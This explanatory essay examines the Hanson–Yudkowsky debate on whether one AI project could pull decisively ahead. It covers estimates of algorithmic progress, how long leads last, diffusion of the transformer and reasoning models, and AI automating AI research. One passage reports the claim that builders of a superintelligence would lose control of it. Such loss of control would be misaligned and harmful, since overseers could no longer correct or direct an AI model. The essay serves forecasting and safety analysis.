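A reader called Patri raised a different objection on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog. He asked why each insight had to be large if more intelligent researchers could find more of them. He imagined "mines" of insights at different levels. People might have exhausted the best mines they can reach, while a smarter AI could open new ones and use what it found to open others.

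Hanson answered that this assumes only one team has the smarter AI, when the question is how one team could get so far ahead. That is a fair reply to the strongest version of the objection, but a small lead might be enough. If a project is four months ahead of its rivals when its AI starts to make research ten times faster, it will have done work that would previously have taken forty months by the time they reach the same point.

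Whether one project gains a decisive edge depends heavily on how fast it improves. In Patri's example, if the world's computing power grows by 59% a year and the leader's by 69%, the leader's advantage after ten years is a factor of only 1.8. At Jane Street, a man in the audience suggested that one project would be more likely to keep the gains if AI rose faster from below human ability to far above it, and Yudkowsky agreed.

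### Their later positions

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned, without studying human games, to play Go better than any person. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, since a fairly simple design had replaced a great deal of human knowledge. Hanson replied that a large advance in one narrow field is little evidence about general intelligence. In 2023 he still argued that one AI could suddenly outgrow all the others only if several unlikely assumptions were all true.

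In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any group that builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it. The AI would then hold the decisive edge, so it would matter little whether a small team or a large company had built it.

### How fast have large insights spread?

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in June 2017, is the best test so far of what happens when someone finds a much better architecture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured its advantage by training transformers and LSTMs, the older kind of network, at several sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The paper estimates that the advantage was about 77-fold at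 the computing budgets typical of 2017.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that they brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times as much computing power in training, although they cost considerably more to run.

| Advance | Introduced by | First prominent rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
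| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite preview, November 2024 | 2 months |

The transformer supports Yudkowsky's belief that one architectural change can be very powerful. It also fits Hanson's point about rearrangement, because translation systems had used its main component, attention, since 2014. Google had a powerful insight and an early start, but neither made it dominant. However, Google published the design, so the twelve months show how long a rival took to build something important with it, not how long the design would have stayed secret.

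OpenAI was more secretive about o1, hiding the model's full reasoning from users and not publishing the training method. Google still released a reasoning model in December 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model (the learned values needed to run it) and explained how it had trained the model. This is better evidence for Hanson's view, since rivals worked out most of the method within four months.

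A rival can copy a method without matching the product, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models became capable of much of the same programming work as the leading closed models only in mid-2026. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but it suggests that a leader can keep a commercial advantage well after others understand its methods.

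### How long do leads last?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI says that the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

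These figures probably understate how secure a leading company's position is. The median is for models rather than companies, so the average lead appears to shorten when a company replaces its own best model, even though the company stays in first place. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would leave out a company's best system if the company kept it private.

Other comparisons show followers staying fairly close without catching up. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. On private tests, which developers cannot easily train for, the lag seems to be nearly twice as long. Epoch AI also found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average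 of seven months and never by less than four.

So far, Hanson has been right that a lead in AI does not quickly turn into control. But these companies all build on the same basic architecture and learn from one another's published work. No known project has found an insight as valuable as the transformer and kept it secret for years, so we can't tell from experience what such a project would gain.

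### Computing power or better algorithms?

Algorithmic progress means using better methods to reach a given level of AI performance with less computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this progress made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computing power developers used for training grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, better algorithms contributed 4.3 of the combined 11.3, or 38%.

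Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, which lowers the share to about a third. Either way, computing power contributed more than algorithms did, which fits Hanson's fifth reason. The algorithmic part looks more like what Yudkowsky expected:

- replacing LSTMs with an early form of the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets;
- the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found in 2022 gave 3.7-fold;
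- all the other changes they included gave 2.6-fold.

On a multiplicative scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. Many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test could explain the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, but the transformer's share would still be 59%.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023. Researchers have also put far less work into making LSTMs run well at large sizes than transformers, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage.

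The results count more clearly against Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario than against the existence of large insights. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, from about eightfold in the easiest comparison to hundreds of times at the largest scale. A small team would have gained much less from it. Such a team might also overlook another design whose benefits appear only in very large models, whereas big companies can find and exploit such designs.

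Progress within an established design looks much more like Hanson's picture. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. Most of the work went into ideas that failed. But the speedrun starts from a small transformer, so its results aren't evidence of what a different architecture might achieve at a larger scale.

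### Why the estimates differ

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. The threefold estimate from Ho and colleagues covers pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while Ho's tenfold estimate from 2026 covers every stage. Some researchers also count better training data as algorithmic progress, while others treat it separately.

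The choice of baseline can affect measured progress even more. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, transformers that use only part of their network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, if developers keep training such models on ever larger computers, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

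This also makes it hard to separate the contributions of computing power and algorithms. If an algorithm saves more as computing power grows, its measured benefit can rise every year without any new discoveries. If a company stopped buying chips, much of its algorithmic progress might stop too.

### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky expected the main acceleration to come once AI could do AI research, and AI companies now use their models for much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its staff went from asking chatbots for short code snippets to using agents that write and edit whole files. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI showing that the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

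Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, which is compatible with Claude's larger share of the work. Even if the work Claude led took no time and the other 74% continued at its old pace, research and development overall would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.

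Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year in the data, so the return is about 1. The Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra index point raised research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

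They estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9% per point on the index. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that an early version of its Mythos model made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since coding agents appeared in early 2025. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about a fourfold gain. At this rate, a 10% gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research for another 5.5% gain, then 3%, and so on, until the total levels off at about 24%.

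The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If we change that rate and keep the other values the same, we get:

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Extra research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | pretraining, from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 23% |
| 3-fold | pretraining, from published models | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of training | 13% |
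| 10-fold | all stages of training, from 2026 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. However, the engineers probably overestimated their own gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. On the other hand, all these figures are averages, and recent models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

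### What could slow the process

Even a strong feedback loop could stall if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power in training. If AI cut one step's share to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other step. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest by quickly picking the fruit within their reach and leaving the higher branches to people. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this comparison some support, since the six AI models that METR tested on an already highly optimised version made only small contributions.

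Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If AI researchers propose ten times as many ideas but have the same number of chips to test them, progress will speed up by much less than ten times. This would favour Hanson's view, because rivals can buy chips too.

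But chips could also help a leader stay ahead. A company with the best AI can earn more, buy more chips and build an even better AI, all without a great insight. Patri suggested a version of this in 2011, in which the best AI makes money by trading and spends it on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues model such economic loops and warn that companies with similar technical skill could end up with very unequal capabilities.

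Progress might also be narrow. AI could become very good at programming, mathematics and raising AI benchmark scores, where it can check its answers quickly, but remain much weaker at work with slow or unclear feedback. A project with such a lead would be formidable, but it would not have the general advantage that humans have over chimpanzees.

### Results that would favour each side

Yudkowsky's position would become more plausible if a company found a new architecture as valuable as the transformer and rivals could not match it for a year or more. It would also gain support if progress kept accelerating without more computing power, especially if the leader's advantage grew at the same time.

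Hanson's position would become more plausible if the best models still replaced one another every few months even when AI led most AI research. It would also become more plausible if large insights kept spreading within months, or if AI agents sped up research mainly by finding many small improvements that every company could use.

If all the leading companies accelerated together, Yudkowsky would be right about the speed of self-improvement and Hanson would be right about rivalry. Outsiders could detect this early only with figures that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
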